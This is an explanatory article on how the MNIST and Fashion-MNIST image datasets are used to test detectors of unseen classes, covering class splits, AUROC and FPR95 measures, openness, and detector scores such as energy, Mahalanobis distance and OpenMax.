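# MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as tests of whether a detector notices unseen categories

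## What are MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and why hide some of their classes?

MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are collections of small greyscale images that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. MNIST holds handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST holds pictures of clothing, and each has ten labelled classes. Researchers also use both to test whether a program can detect that an image belongs to none of the classes in its training data, though neither collection was designed for this.

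An ordinary classifier must assign every image to one of the classes it was trained on. Its last step, a function called softmax, turns the network's raw outputs into ten probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. Given a letter, a shoe or plain static, a digit classifier still returns a digit, often with a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, and the probability of the predicted digit averaged 91%. The design assumes that the classes in the training data are the only ones that exist, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the closed-set assumption.

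Adding an eleventh class, "none of these", would require training examples of it, but there is no end to the things that are not digits, and nobody collects images of a category they didn't foresee. Valdenegro-Toro notes that a classifier trained to separate digits from one chosen set of non-digits will probably do well on that set and fail on non-digits of another kind.

To test a detector on an unseen category, researchers hide one they already have. For example, they might remove every 9 from the training images, train on the digits 0 through 8 (the known classes), and then test on all ten digits to see whether the detector recognizes the 9s (the held-out class) as unfamiliar. Because every test image has a label, they can count how many 9s the detector caught. Many tests hold out four digits, or nine, instead of one.

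### The two datasets

MNIST descends from two collections of handwriting that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered around 1990. According to LeCun's *MNIST handwritten digit database*, Census Bureau employees wrote one and high-school students wrote the other, and the employees' digits were much cleaner and easier to recognise. NIST had intended the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing. MNIST's creators mixed the two so that results would not depend on whose writing was in which set. They also scaled the digits to a standard size and centred them, according to *The MNIST Database* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, or 784 numbers.

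The MNIST test set originally had 60,000 digits, but its creators distributed only 10,000. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced each digit back to its NIST source and its writer, and rebuilt the other 50,000. They used these to check whether 25 years of tuning classifiers against the same 10,000 images had made comparisons between classifiers unreliable. Error rates on the rebuilt digits differed slightly from those on the original 10,000, but the ranking of classifiers stayed largely the same.

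By then the digits were no longer much of a challenge. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes MNIST as widely considered too easy for current research. The dataset appealed to researchers because it was small enough for testing ideas quickly and came with software libraries.

Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, set out to keep that convenience and make the task harder. They worked at Zalando, a European online clothing retailer, and started from its product photographs. For each of 70,000 products they took the front view, shrank it to 28 by 28 pixels, converted it to grey and inverted the brightness, which leaves a light garment on a dark ground, much like MNIST's light digits. They left out white products, which barely showed against the pale studio background. The ten classes are:

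- T-shirt/top, pullover, shirt, coat and dress
- trouser
- sandal, sneaker and ankle boot
- bag

Fashion-MNIST has the same file format as MNIST and the same division into 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, so a programmer can switch datasets by changing one web address. The best classifier in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, a support vector machine, labelled 89.7% of the garments and 97.3% of the digits correctly. Neural networks had already passed 99.7% accuracy on MNIST.

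A dataset that is easy to classify doesn't necessarily have hidden classes that are easy to detect, which is part of why both sets remain in use. They are less prominent than they were, though. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark suite, no longer uses MNIST as training data and keeps it only as a source of unfamiliar images for classifiers of colour photographs. Yet *TriScore* (2026), a new detector, is still tested with six digits as the known classes, and *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) still trains on MNIST and uses Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar input.

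### Four research fields with one question

At least four research fields use tests of this kind, and they developed largely separately. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) sorts them by the data a detector gets and the answer it must give. Input is "in-distribution" if it comes from the same source as the training data and "out-of-distribution", or OOD, if it doesn't.

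| Field | Training data | Required output | Typical test with MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Normal images, treated as a single group | Normal or anomalous | One digit is normal, the other nine are anomalies |
| Novelty detection | Images of one or several known classes | Known or new | One digit against nine, or six against four |
| Open-set recognition | Labelled images of several known classes | The name of a known class, or "unknown" | Six digits against four |
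| OOD detection | Usually a whole labelled dataset, sometimes with extra foreign images | The name of a known class, or rejection | All ten digits against another dataset |

Anomaly detection has the broadest target, since it looks for scratches on familiar products as well as unfamiliar products. Novelty detection looks only for new kinds of things, which its practitioners tend to treat as material to learn from, whereas an anomaly suggests a fault or fraud. When the training data contain only one normal class, both fields work in the one-class setting, where a detector can't build on a classifier because there are no classes to tell apart.

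Open-set recognition requires a system to classify known classes correctly as well as reject unseen ones, so a system that rejects every held-out 9 but confuses 3s with 5s has failed half the task. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has the same two requirements and differs mostly by convention. Open-set researchers divide the classes of a single dataset into known and unseen, while OOD researchers take the unseen classes from a second dataset. OOD researchers also allow training on images collected from outside the known classes, which open-set researchers discourage.

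The borders between these fields have been blurring. Zhang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and OOD detection as one goal under two names, and object that each field develops and compares its methods on its own benchmarks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) notes that authors often use the two terms interchangeably. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) searched leading conferences for papers that used models trained on images and text together. They found none on open-set recognition, whose class splits had become the "hard" variant of OOD detection. Work on one-class detection of new categories had also dwindled, partly because scores on its usual colour-photograph tests had reached about 99%. A paper's training data and required output are therefore a better guide to what the experimenters did than the name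 of its field.

### What differs about an unseen image

An image can be unfamiliar because of what it shows or how it shows it. In Yang and colleagues' survey, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of images while the set of labels stays the same, as when a 7 has a bar through the stem, is written in fainter ink, or appears on grey paper. Semantic shift is a change in the labels, as when a class appears that the training data lacked. It also changes the distribution of images, since a new kind of object looks different.

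The two usually call for opposite responses. A digit reader should still read the crossed 7 but should reject the letter A. In medical imaging, however, a hospital may want a model to reject any image that differs from its training data, even if only in style. Most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift, which is a good reason to hide a class instead of bringing in images from another source. A held-out 9 was scanned, scaled and centred in the same way as the known digits, and came from the same two groups of writers. A detector that flags it cannot be reacting to a different camera or background.

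Researchers also grade unfamiliar input by distance, and here the vocabulary gets loose. Near OOD input resembles the training data closely, far OOD input hardly at all, and the near kind is normally harder to detect. Beyond that rough sense, definitions diverge:

- Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark suite, count input as near if only the meaning changes, and as far if the style obviously changes too.
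- *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) calls input near when both labels and style are similar, and far when both differ.
- Zhang and colleagues, faced with the thousand varied classes of the photograph collection ImageNet, group the foreign datasets by how well existing detectors do on them.

Under the last of these definitions, "near OOD is harder" is not a finding, because datasets are classed as near by their difficulty. Sources also disagree about Fashion-MNIST. OpenOOD classes it as near to MNIST because the two share a style of background, but Valdenegro-Toro lists it as far, in a table that draws on OpenOOD. A held-out digit avoids this dispute because it is near under any of the definitions based on meaning and style.

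### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector usually gives each image a detector score, and a higher score means that the image is more likely to be from an unseen class. A simple score is one minus the classifier's highest class probability. The system rejects an image x if its score S(x) is at least a chosen threshold λ and accepts it otherwise. Lowering the threshold catches more images from unseen classes but also rejects more from known classes, so the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

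Comparing detectors at one arbitrary threshold would therefore be unfair, and the usual measure avoids choosing one. The AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", takes its name from a graph that plots the share of correct detections against the share of false alarms as the threshold moves. The area under that graph equals a probability that is much easier to picture. Draw one unseen and one known image at random; the AUROC is the chance that the unseen one has the higher score. Ties count half, as *In or Out?* (2023) specifies:

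AUROC = P(unseen score > known score) + ½ P(unseen score = known score)

Suppose three known images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three unseen images score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Pairing each unseen image with each known one gives nine pairs. The unseen images at 0.6 and 0.9 score higher than all three known images, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than all but the one at 0.4. The unseen image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would give 1.

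AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network classified random noise as a digit with 91% confidence, but its confidence was usually even higher for real digits. Its scores were therefore still of some use for detecting the noise, with an AUROC of 0.90.

A working system needs a threshold, and a second measure, FPR95, fixes one. FPR95 is the share of unseen images that the system wrongly accepts when its threshold lets 95% of known images through, so lower is better. The developer can set this threshold from known images alone, which may be the only ones available before deployment. But the threshold also rejects the other 5% of known images, which means 500 false alarms for every 10,000 known images, however rare unseen images are.

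The "FP" in FPR@95 stands for "false positive", and papers differ on which group is the positive one. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both call known images positive. The benchmark suite OpenOOD treated known images as positive in its 2022 version and unseen ones as positive in its 2023 version. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical benchmark, calls unseen images positive but describes its FPR@95 at the point where 95% of known data are classified correctly, which follows the convention that known images are positive.

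None of this affects the AUROC, provided that the labels and the scores are both reversed. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, if S > E, then −E > −S, so the same pairs count as correctly ranked. Reversing only the labels or only the scores would change the 0.89 above to 0.11.

FPR95, unlike AUROC, depends on which group is called positive. Suppose the third known image in the same set of six scores 0.7 instead of 0.4. With so few images, "95%" effectively means "all". If the known images are positive, the system must accept all three, so the threshold must lie just above 0.7. It then also accepts two of the three unseen images, an error of 67%. If the unseen images are positive, the system must catch all of them, so the threshold drops to 0.3. It then wrongly rejects one of the three known images, an error of 33%. The AUROC is 7/9 either way. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification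 of Maritime Objects* (2023) found studies that cite one another and switch between the two versions without saying so, which makes their FPR95 figures unsafe to compare.

Even within one paper, the two measures can give quite different impressions of a detector. In *TriScore*'s six-digit test, an older detector called GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.935, which looks good, but an FPR95 of 36%. Whichever group was treated as positive, more than a third of the other group fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

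## How are classes divided into known and held-out ones?

Most papers divide the classes in much the same way. For MNIST, Hassen and Chan (2018), in *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition*, picked six digits at random as the known classes, removed images of the other four from the training set and left the test set unchanged. A complete experiment has six steps.

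1. Choose the known classes, at random or by hand.
2. Delete every image of the other classes from the training data, and also from the validation data, the labelled images set aside for tuning. With six digits known, about 36,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images remain.
3. Train the classifier or detector on these images. A classifier now has six outputs instead of ten.
4. Give each of the 10,000 test images a detector score. All the held-out classes now share one correct label, "unknown".
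5. Compute the AUROC or another measure from the scores.
6. Repeat everything with other known classes and average the results.

In open-set recognition, step 5 also covers assigning images from known classes to the correct class. In *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018) measure this with detection switched off.

Papers differ most in how they handle validation data. Jia and Chan (2021), in *Self-supervised Detransformation Autoencoder for Representation Learning in Open Set Recognition*, set their threshold using only the training images, so that it rejects the 1% with the highest scores. Cao, Luo and Klabjan (2020), in *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, skipped the second half of step 2. Their validation set for Fashion-MNIST contains 6,000 images of known classes and 4,000 of held-out ones, and they chose the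 threshold that worked best on it. The network never trained on those 4,000 images, but they chose the threshold using the same classes that are meant to be unseen in the test.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a system in use would not know the mix of known and unknown images in advance, so they also report results with a single threshold, the average of the best thresholds for different numbers of held-out classes. That average still comes from images of the held-out classes. Measuring AUROC, which requires no threshold, avoids this problem.

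### One known class, nine, or six

In the one-class setting, the detector trains on a single class, such as trousers, and the other nine classes count as anomalies. Researchers run the test ten times, using each class once as the normal one, and average the results. Each average mixes hard comparisons with easy ones. When sneakers are the normal class, for example, ankle boots are hard to tell apart from them and dresses are easy.

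Park, Seo and Kim (2025) still apply this setting to Fashion-MNIST in *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks*, though they object that it yields one model per class and assumes that somebody knows which model to use. Saei and Arashloo (2026), in *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin ℓp-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection*, also test one garment against the rest, but they train their detector on labelled anomalies from the other classes as well as on normal images, with 10%, 50% or 75% as many anomalies as normal images. The other classes are therefore not held out in the sense used here. Saei and Arashloo list such detectors separately from those that learn from normal images only, and readers comparing AUROCs across papers need to do the same.

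Researchers can also hold out one class and train the detector on the other nine, which is nearly the reverse of the one-class setting. The known digits then cover most of the shapes that digits take, and the detector must notice a tenth shape among them. This is closer to the situation of a system trained on most of the categories in its field that encounters a new one. Like the one-class setting, this design has only ten possible splits, so researchers can run all of them instead of choosing some at random.

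Open-set recognition studies usually train on six of the ten classes and hold out the other four, which may have little in common with each other. There are 210 ways to choose the six known classes, and studies rarely train a network for each. Neal and colleagues averaged over five random splits. *Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2020) did the same and called this the "established benchmark evaluation protocol". *TriScore* still used the design in 2026, in its six-digit test.

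Five splits are a small sample of the 210 possible ones. In any one split a given digit has a 40% chance of being held out, so the chance that it is never held out in five splits is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Jia and Chan used three splits of each dataset and trained ten times on each split. The ten runs on a split differ only through the randomness of training, such as the network's starting weights. With three splits, the chance that a given digit is never held out is 0.6³, or about 22%, so on average about two of the ten digits are never held out.

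Results can differ a good deal from one split to the next. *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* (2021) warns of a large variance when researchers average over five random splits, and lists the classes and results of each split separately. This is useful because when two papers use different splits, part of the gap between their averages comes from the choice of classes, and readers can't tell how much from the averages alone.

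In a further test, Park and colleagues train one model on half of the classes and count the other half as anomalies. Instead of drawing classes at random, they use four fixed splits of Fashion-MNIST based on the dataset's class numbers. The normal classes are 0 to 4, 5 to 9, the even numbers, or the odd numbers. Fixed splits make results comparable across papers, though class numbers are an arbitrary way to group clothes.

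### Groups picked by hand

Some researchers choose the held-out classes by meaning. In their Fashion-MNIST test, Cao and colleagues trained on garments that cover the torso or legs (T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts) and held out bags and footwear (sandals, sneakers and ankle boots).

Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, held out the three kinds of shoe and kept bags among the known classes. They wanted the training data to contain no information about shoes. Holding out all three makes it clearer what counts as unfamiliar, because a network trained on sandals and ankle boots would still learn what footwear looks like and might classify a sneaker as an ankle boot.

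Holding out all the shoes together also makes the test easier. A shoe photographed from the side has a different outline from a coat or a pair of trousers, so it doesn't closely resemble any of the known classes. Most of the distance-based detectors that Sjögren and Trygg tried found the shoes without much trouble. Holding out only shirts is harder, because T-shirts, pullovers and coats remain in the training data, and at 28 by 28 pixels all of them are light shapes with a trunk and two sleeves. A classifier that has never seen a shirt can label it as one of these with high confidence. Even with the shoes removed, Sjögren and Trygg's network mislabelled about one in ten test images, which suggests that some of the remaining classes look alike.

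Random draws rarely divide the classes this neatly. Of the 210 ways to hold out four of the ten Fashion-MNIST classes, only seven hold out all three kinds of shoe. In 194 of the 210, the four most similar tops (T-shirt, pullover, shirt and coat) are split between the known and held-out groups. A detector's result on either hand-picked group is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a typical random split.

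In a more unusual test, Cao and colleagues merged the digits 0 and 2 into a known class called "even" and 1 and 3 into one called "odd", and held out the digits 4 to 9. They wanted each known class to contain two distinct shapes because their method can represent a class as several clusters. The correct answer for a 4 is "unknown", even though 4 is an even number, because the network has learned to recognize even digits only by the shapes of 0 and 2.

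### How many of the test images are unseen

Both datasets have about 1,000 test images per class, so the number of held-out classes determines how many test images are unseen. The one-class setting, with one known class and nine held out, gives roughly 1,000 normal images and 9,000 anomalous ones. Most applications have the opposite imbalance, and a much larger one, because nearly everything that passes a factory camera or a postal scanner is familiar. Even with nine known classes and one held out, about 10% of the test images are unseen, which is a high share for an unexpected category.

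The mix of unseen images is also artificial. When four digits are held out, each makes up about a quarter of the unseen images, whereas in practice a new product or disease may appear alone, with many examples in a short time.

Because the AUROC compares images in pairs, these proportions do not affect it on average, but they strongly affect precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose that a detector flags 90% of unseen images and 5% of known ones in every design:

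| Test | Known images | Unseen images | False alarms | Correct alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known class, nine held out | 1,000 | 9,000 | 50 | 8,100 | 99% |
| Five known, five held out | 5,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 4,500 | 95% |
| Six known, four held out | 6,000 | 4,000 | 300 | 3,600 | 92% |
| Seven known, three held out | 7,000 | 3,000 | 350 | 2,700 | 89% |
| Nine known, one held out | 9,000 | 1,000 | 450 | 900 | 67% |
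| A stream with one unseen image in 1,000 | 9,990 | 10 | about 500 | 9 | 2% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but the share of its alarms that are correct drops from nearly all in the one-class setting to almost none in the stream.

Many open-set papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of unseen images that the detector catches). F1 also depends on the proportions of known and unseen images. Neal and colleagues prefer AUROC partly because nobody knows at training time how rare or common the unknown classes will be. Jia and Chan report the ordinary AUROC and a second version that covers only the part of the curve with false-alarm rates up to 10%. They argue that higher rates are especially undesirable when known images far outnumber unseen ones. In the stream above, however, even a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high.

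### Openness

Papers often describe a split by a single number called openness. It goes back to Scheirer and colleagues' *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), the paper that gave open-set recognition its formal definition. Miller and colleagues state it as

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

The training classes are those in the training data, the target classes are those the system must be able to name, and the test classes are all those in the test set, both known and held-out. In the tests described here, the training and target classes are the same. If no classes are held out, all three counts are equal and openness is zero, and openness rises towards 100% as held-out classes are added.

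With six known digits and four held out, there are six training classes, ten test classes and six target classes, so the openness is 1 − √(12/16), or 13.4%. With nine known digits and one held out, it is 1 − √(18/19), or 2.7%. With one known digit and nine held out, it is 1 − √(2/11), or 57.4%.

A shorter formula is also in circulation:

openness = 1 − √(known classes / all classes)

Another version of the openness formula counts every test class as a target class. For six known digits and four held-out ones, it gives 22.5% instead of the original formula's 13.4%, so two papers can report different openness for the same test. It gives 5.1% for nine known digits and one held-out digit, and 68.4% for one known and nine held-out. Both versions rank the splits in the same order, but their percentages can't be compared directly.

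Both versions of the formula only count classes, and the count can depend on how someone chose to label the images. In Cao and colleagues' test with "even" and "odd" digits, the original formula gives 24% if 0, 1, 2 and 3 count as four known classes, but 37% if the same images count as the two classes the network was trained to name.

A larger weakness is that neither formula accounts for how similar the classes are. Miller and colleagues treat higher openness as a sign of a harder test, but add that the visual similarity of known and unknown classes also matters. One of their benchmarks has 20 known categories of colour photograph and 180 held-out ones, some as similar to each other as different breeds of dog. Its openness is 57%, the same as when one digit is known and nine are held out, because the ratio of known to held-out classes is the same.

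Park and colleagues' results on Fashion-MNIST are the reverse of what one would expect from openness. All five detectors with results in both settings did better with one normal class (openness 57%) than with five (18%). Their AUROCs were 0.94 to 0.95 with one normal class and averaged 0.86 to 0.92 over the four splits with five. A single kind of garment is a narrow category to learn, which may outweigh the greater number of unfamiliar classes.

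The differences are larger still between splits with the same openness. The six detectors in Park and colleagues' comparison had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 when classes 0 to 4 were normal, but 0.69 to 0.88 when classes 5 to 9 were normal. The likely cause is class 6, shirts. In the first split, shirts are the only held-out class that closely resembles a known garment. In the second, shirts are known, and three of the five held-out classes (T-shirts, pullovers and coats) look like them.

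## How does a classifier detect a held-out digit or garment, and how well?

A classifier trained on six digits has six outputs, and none of them means "something else". A detector score therefore has to come from numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Several layers turn the 784 pixels of an image into a shorter list of numbers, the features. The network that Neal and colleagues used for the six-digit test in 2018, which became the usual one for such tests, has 128 features. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each known class. These sums are the logits, and softmax converts them into probabilities:

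p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of class k. Researchers have built scores from the probabilities, the logits and the features. Changing the score doesn't require retraining the network. But van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* that no score can separate known from unseen images if the network gives both the same features.

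### Probabilities, logits and energy

Three common scores need only the logits:

- softmax score = 1 − max p_k
- maximum-logit score = −max z_k
- energy = −log Σ exp(z_k)

The minus signs make a higher score mean that the image is more likely to be unseen. The three scores can rank the same images differently, as these examples with three known classes show:

| Image | Logits | Highest probability | Softmax score | Maximum-logit score | Energy |
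|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 0.21 | −2 | −2.24 |
| B | (10, 8, 8) | 0.79 | 0.21 | −10 | −10.24 |
| C | (4, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 0.04 | −4 | −4.04 |

B's logits are A's with 8 added to each. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so A and B have the same softmax score. The other two scores rank A as much less familiar than B, because the network found little evidence for any class in A and a lot of evidence for all three in B. B has a higher softmax score than C because B's evidence is spread over three classes, but C has the higher maximum-logit score and energy.

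A short identity shows how the scores are related:

−log(max p_k) = log Σ exp(z_k) − max z_k

The left side ranks images exactly as the softmax score does. The right side is the gap between the quantities behind the energy and the maximum-logit score, so the softmax score depends on this gap and not on the overall size of the logits. With six classes the gap is at most log 6, or about 1.8, so energy and maximum logit usually rank images in nearly the same order, though they can differ on ambiguous images. For example, an image with logits (5, 5, 0) has a lower maximum than one with logits (5.5, 0, 0), so the maximum-logit score ranks it as less familiar. The energy score ranks it as more familiar because its energy is lower (−5.70 against −5.51).

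The size of the logits is informative because of how networks learn. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Moving from A's logits to C's cuts the loss from 0.24 to 0.04 if the first class is correct, but raises it from 2.24 to 4.04 if the second is. Training therefore enlarges the logits for images the network classifies reliably and limits them for doubtful ones.

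Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, observed this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of the squared features) during training. The length was about the same for known and held-out classes at first, then grew considerably more for the known ones. Length alone, without any information about which class an image resembled, was a good detector score.

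### Distances between features

Features also allow a direct comparison with the training images. Jia and Chan average the features of each known class and score a new image by its squared distance to the nearest average:

S(x) = min_k ‖φ(x) − μ_k‖²

where φ(x) is the feature vector of image x and μ_k is the mean for class k. They set one threshold for all classes. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2024), in *Informed Decision-Making through Advancements in Open Set Recognition and Unknown Sample Detection*, set a separate one for each class, at the 99th percentile of its training images' distances, and found this more accurate.

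Plain distance treats every direction alike, even though known images may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

S(x) = min_k (φ(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_k)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within classes and how the features vary together. Suppose 7s typically vary by 3 units in a feature that tracks slant and by 1 unit in an unrelated feature that tracks curvature. A digit that differs from the average 7 by 3 units of slant then scores 1, while one that differs by 3 units of curvature scores 9.

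Both formulas assume that each class forms a single cluster. Mahdavi and Carvalho acknowledge that one mean describes a class poorly if its images come in several distinct forms, such as 7s with and without a bar through the stem. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this assumption by measuring the distance to the closest training images, or to the k-th closest, but the detector must then store the features of every training image, about 36,000 with six known digits.

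OpenMax, a method from 2016 and the first to apply deep learning to open-set recognition, converts distances into probabilities. It works in five steps.

1. For each known class, average the network's activations (the outputs of a late layer) over the correctly classified training images.
2. Measure how far each training image lies from its class average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest of these distances.
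4. For a new image, use the curve to estimate the probability that the image is an outlier for each class.
5. Reduce the class's logit accordingly, give the amount removed to an extra "unknown" output, and apply softmax to all the outputs.

Cao and colleagues calculate the probability that an image at distance d belongs to a class as exp(−(d/η)^m), where η and m come from the fit. With η = 5 and m = 4, for example, the class has a fairly sharp boundary, since the probability falls from 94% at a distance of 2.5 to 37% at 5 and 0.6% at 7.5.

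Distance scores work well only if the known classes form tight clusters, and training with cross-entropy doesn't guarantee that. Images A and B have the same probabilities and therefore the same loss, yet their logits are almost 14 units apart. Miller and colleagues explain that the loss doesn't penalize the distance between such images. Their method, class anchor clustering, fixes a target point for each class before training and penalizes distance from it.

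Cao and colleagues criticize the Weibull step as well, because a few training images far from their class mean can badly distort a curve fitted to the largest distances. In their Fashion-MNIST test, with bags and footwear held out, they applied both the Weibull rule and a plain threshold on the distance to the nearest mean to the same network's features. As they added held-out classes, the F1 score fell faster with the Weibull rule.

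They also propose dividing the distance to the nearest mean by the average distance to the other means. The ratio is 0 at the centre of a class and 1 at a point equally far from all the means, so it gives high scores to images that fall between classes, as a shape that is half 3 and half 8 might.

### Training on invented unknowns

Neal and colleagues gave the classifier an extra "unknown" class and generated the training images for it. They first trained an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a generator, which turns a code back into a realistic image. Starting from the code E(x) of a real digit x, their program searches for a nearby code c that minimizes

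‖c − E(x)‖² + log(1 + Σ exp(z_k))

where the z_k are the logits that an ordinary classifier gives to the image generated from c. The squared distance keeps the new image similar to the real one, while the logarithm shrinks as the logits of all the known classes fall. The result, a "counterfactual image", should look like handwriting without being a convincing example of any known digit. Neal and colleagues generated 6,400 of these, added them to the training data as a seventh class, and trained a new classifier. Its detector score is the probability of the "unknown" class minus the highest probability of any known class.

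The logarithm in this formula depends only on the energy, because Σ exp(z_k) equals exp(−energy). The program in effect searches for high-energy images close to real ones, although researchers proposed energy as a detector score only in 2020. The logarithm also equals −log of the probability of an extra class whose logit is always zero. That probability would be about 10% for image A and about 0.004% for image B.

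Mahdavi and Carvalho doubt that generated images can match the variety of real unknowns, though digits may be a favourable case. Neal and colleagues also tested a version of an earlier method that trains on blends of known classes, and it did better than OpenMax on digits but not on CIFAR-10. They suggest that a blend of two digits may resemble a real digit the network has not seen, whereas a blend of two animals is less likely to look like a third animal.

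Researchers can also train the extra class on real images from categories outside the known ones. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that this simple method outperformed more elaborate ones on CIFAR images and ImageNet. In the MNIST test with six known digits and four held out, no digits remain for this training.

### Six known digits, from 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Neal and colleagues compared four detectors on five random splits of MNIST. The AUROC averaged 0.978 for the softmax score, 0.981 for OpenMax, 0.984 for blends and 0.988 for counterfactual images. The softmax score ranked 2.2% of the pairs wrongly and counterfactual images 1.2%, a substantial improvement. But the standard deviations across splits were 0.004 to 0.006, so the differences between successive methods were smaller than the typical effect of choosing different digits. OpenMax's score may also be inflated, because Neal and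 colleagues chose one of its settings to maximize AUROC, which requires unseen images.

Many later papers took their softmax baseline from these results. Vaze and colleagues found that Neal and colleagues had trained their networks for only 30 epochs (passes through the training data), so new methods were competing with an undertrained baseline. They retrained the same network for 600 epochs, with a better learning-rate schedule and randomly altered copies of the training images, and applied similar improvements to two specialised methods. On MNIST the average AUROCs were:

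| Method | As first published | Retrained by Vaze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Maximum-logit score | – | 0.993 |
| Counterfactual images | 0.988 | 0.985 |
| OpenHybrid | 0.995 | – |
| ARPL with generated samples | 0.997 | 0.992 |

OpenHybrid estimates how densely the training images fill each region of feature space. ARPL learns a "reciprocal point" for each class that represents everything outside that class, and treats images close to all of these points as unseen. The version of ARPL in the table also trains on generated samples.

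Across the six standard tests, the retrained baseline with the maximum-logit score matched the retrained ARPL to within 0.03 percentage points on average. It beat the best published results on four of the tests, but not on MNIST, where the published ARPL figure is still higher, at 0.997 against 0.993. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation across splits for either the softmax baseline or ARPL, though using the same splits for both methods removes part of that variation from the comparison. Switching from softmax to the maximum logit had a clearer effect, halving the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 1.4% to 0.7%.

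In October 2026 *TriScore* compared 16 detectors on a six-digit test. All of them are scores for a finished classifier. The results for the main types are:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.978 | 8.7% |
| Maximum logit | 0.977 | 8.8% |
| TriScore | 0.970 | 11.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.962 | 14.7% |
| Softmax | 0.961 | 12.4% |

None of the 16 reached the 0.993 that Vaze and colleagues reported five years earlier. The classifiers were trained separately, so the gap suggests that training matters at least as much as the choice among good scores. Two of the other detectors, ASH and SCALE, adjust the features before computing the energy. Their results match plain energy's to two decimals on all four of *TriScore*'s open-set tests, so the adjustment apparently had no effect there, and the three are best counted as one result.

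TriScore combines an energy score with two others, but it did slightly worse than the energy score alone. One component checks whether the prediction stays the same when the image is mirrored. This check is reasonable for photographs of animals, but a mirrored 2 is no longer a 2, and *TriScore* includes digits among the cases where flipping may be unsafe.

The maximum logit beat softmax on MNIST in both the 2021 and the 2026 results, but softmax was slightly ahead in *TriScore*'s test with six known classes of CIFAR-10, with 0.855 against 0.847. Distance scores depend even more on the network. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared four scores on three pretrained networks, using other images. With ResNet-50, an older network, energy was best at 0.646 and the Mahalanobis score fell below chance, at 0.481. With CLIP, a network trained on images and text together, all four scores were between 0.84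 and 0.88, with nearest neighbours narrowly ahead.

*On the Learning with Augmented Class via Forests* (2025) also divides ten-class image sets into six known classes and four others, but its training data include unlabelled images of all ten. Its results therefore don't measure how well a classifier detects classes that were absent from training.

### Does a better classifier make a better detector?

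Vaze and colleagues argue that classifiers that are more accurate on their known classes are also better at detecting unseen ones. They trained the softmax baseline and two versions of ARPL on five splits of each standard dataset, and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC. The correlation could have been negative, since a network that fits its known classes very closely might be worse at noticing anything else.

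That figure pools several datasets, though, so it may partly reflect that digits are easier than photographs in both respects. Evidence from single datasets is more convincing. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs from 200 categories, better training raised the baseline's accuracy from 64% to 84% and its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.83. On ImageNet, the correlation was at least 0.99 among ResNets, a family of networks with similar designs. Among networks of very different designs, it was 0.88 when the held-out classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't.

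Their explanation rests on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right about 80% of the images that it labels with 80% confidence:

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

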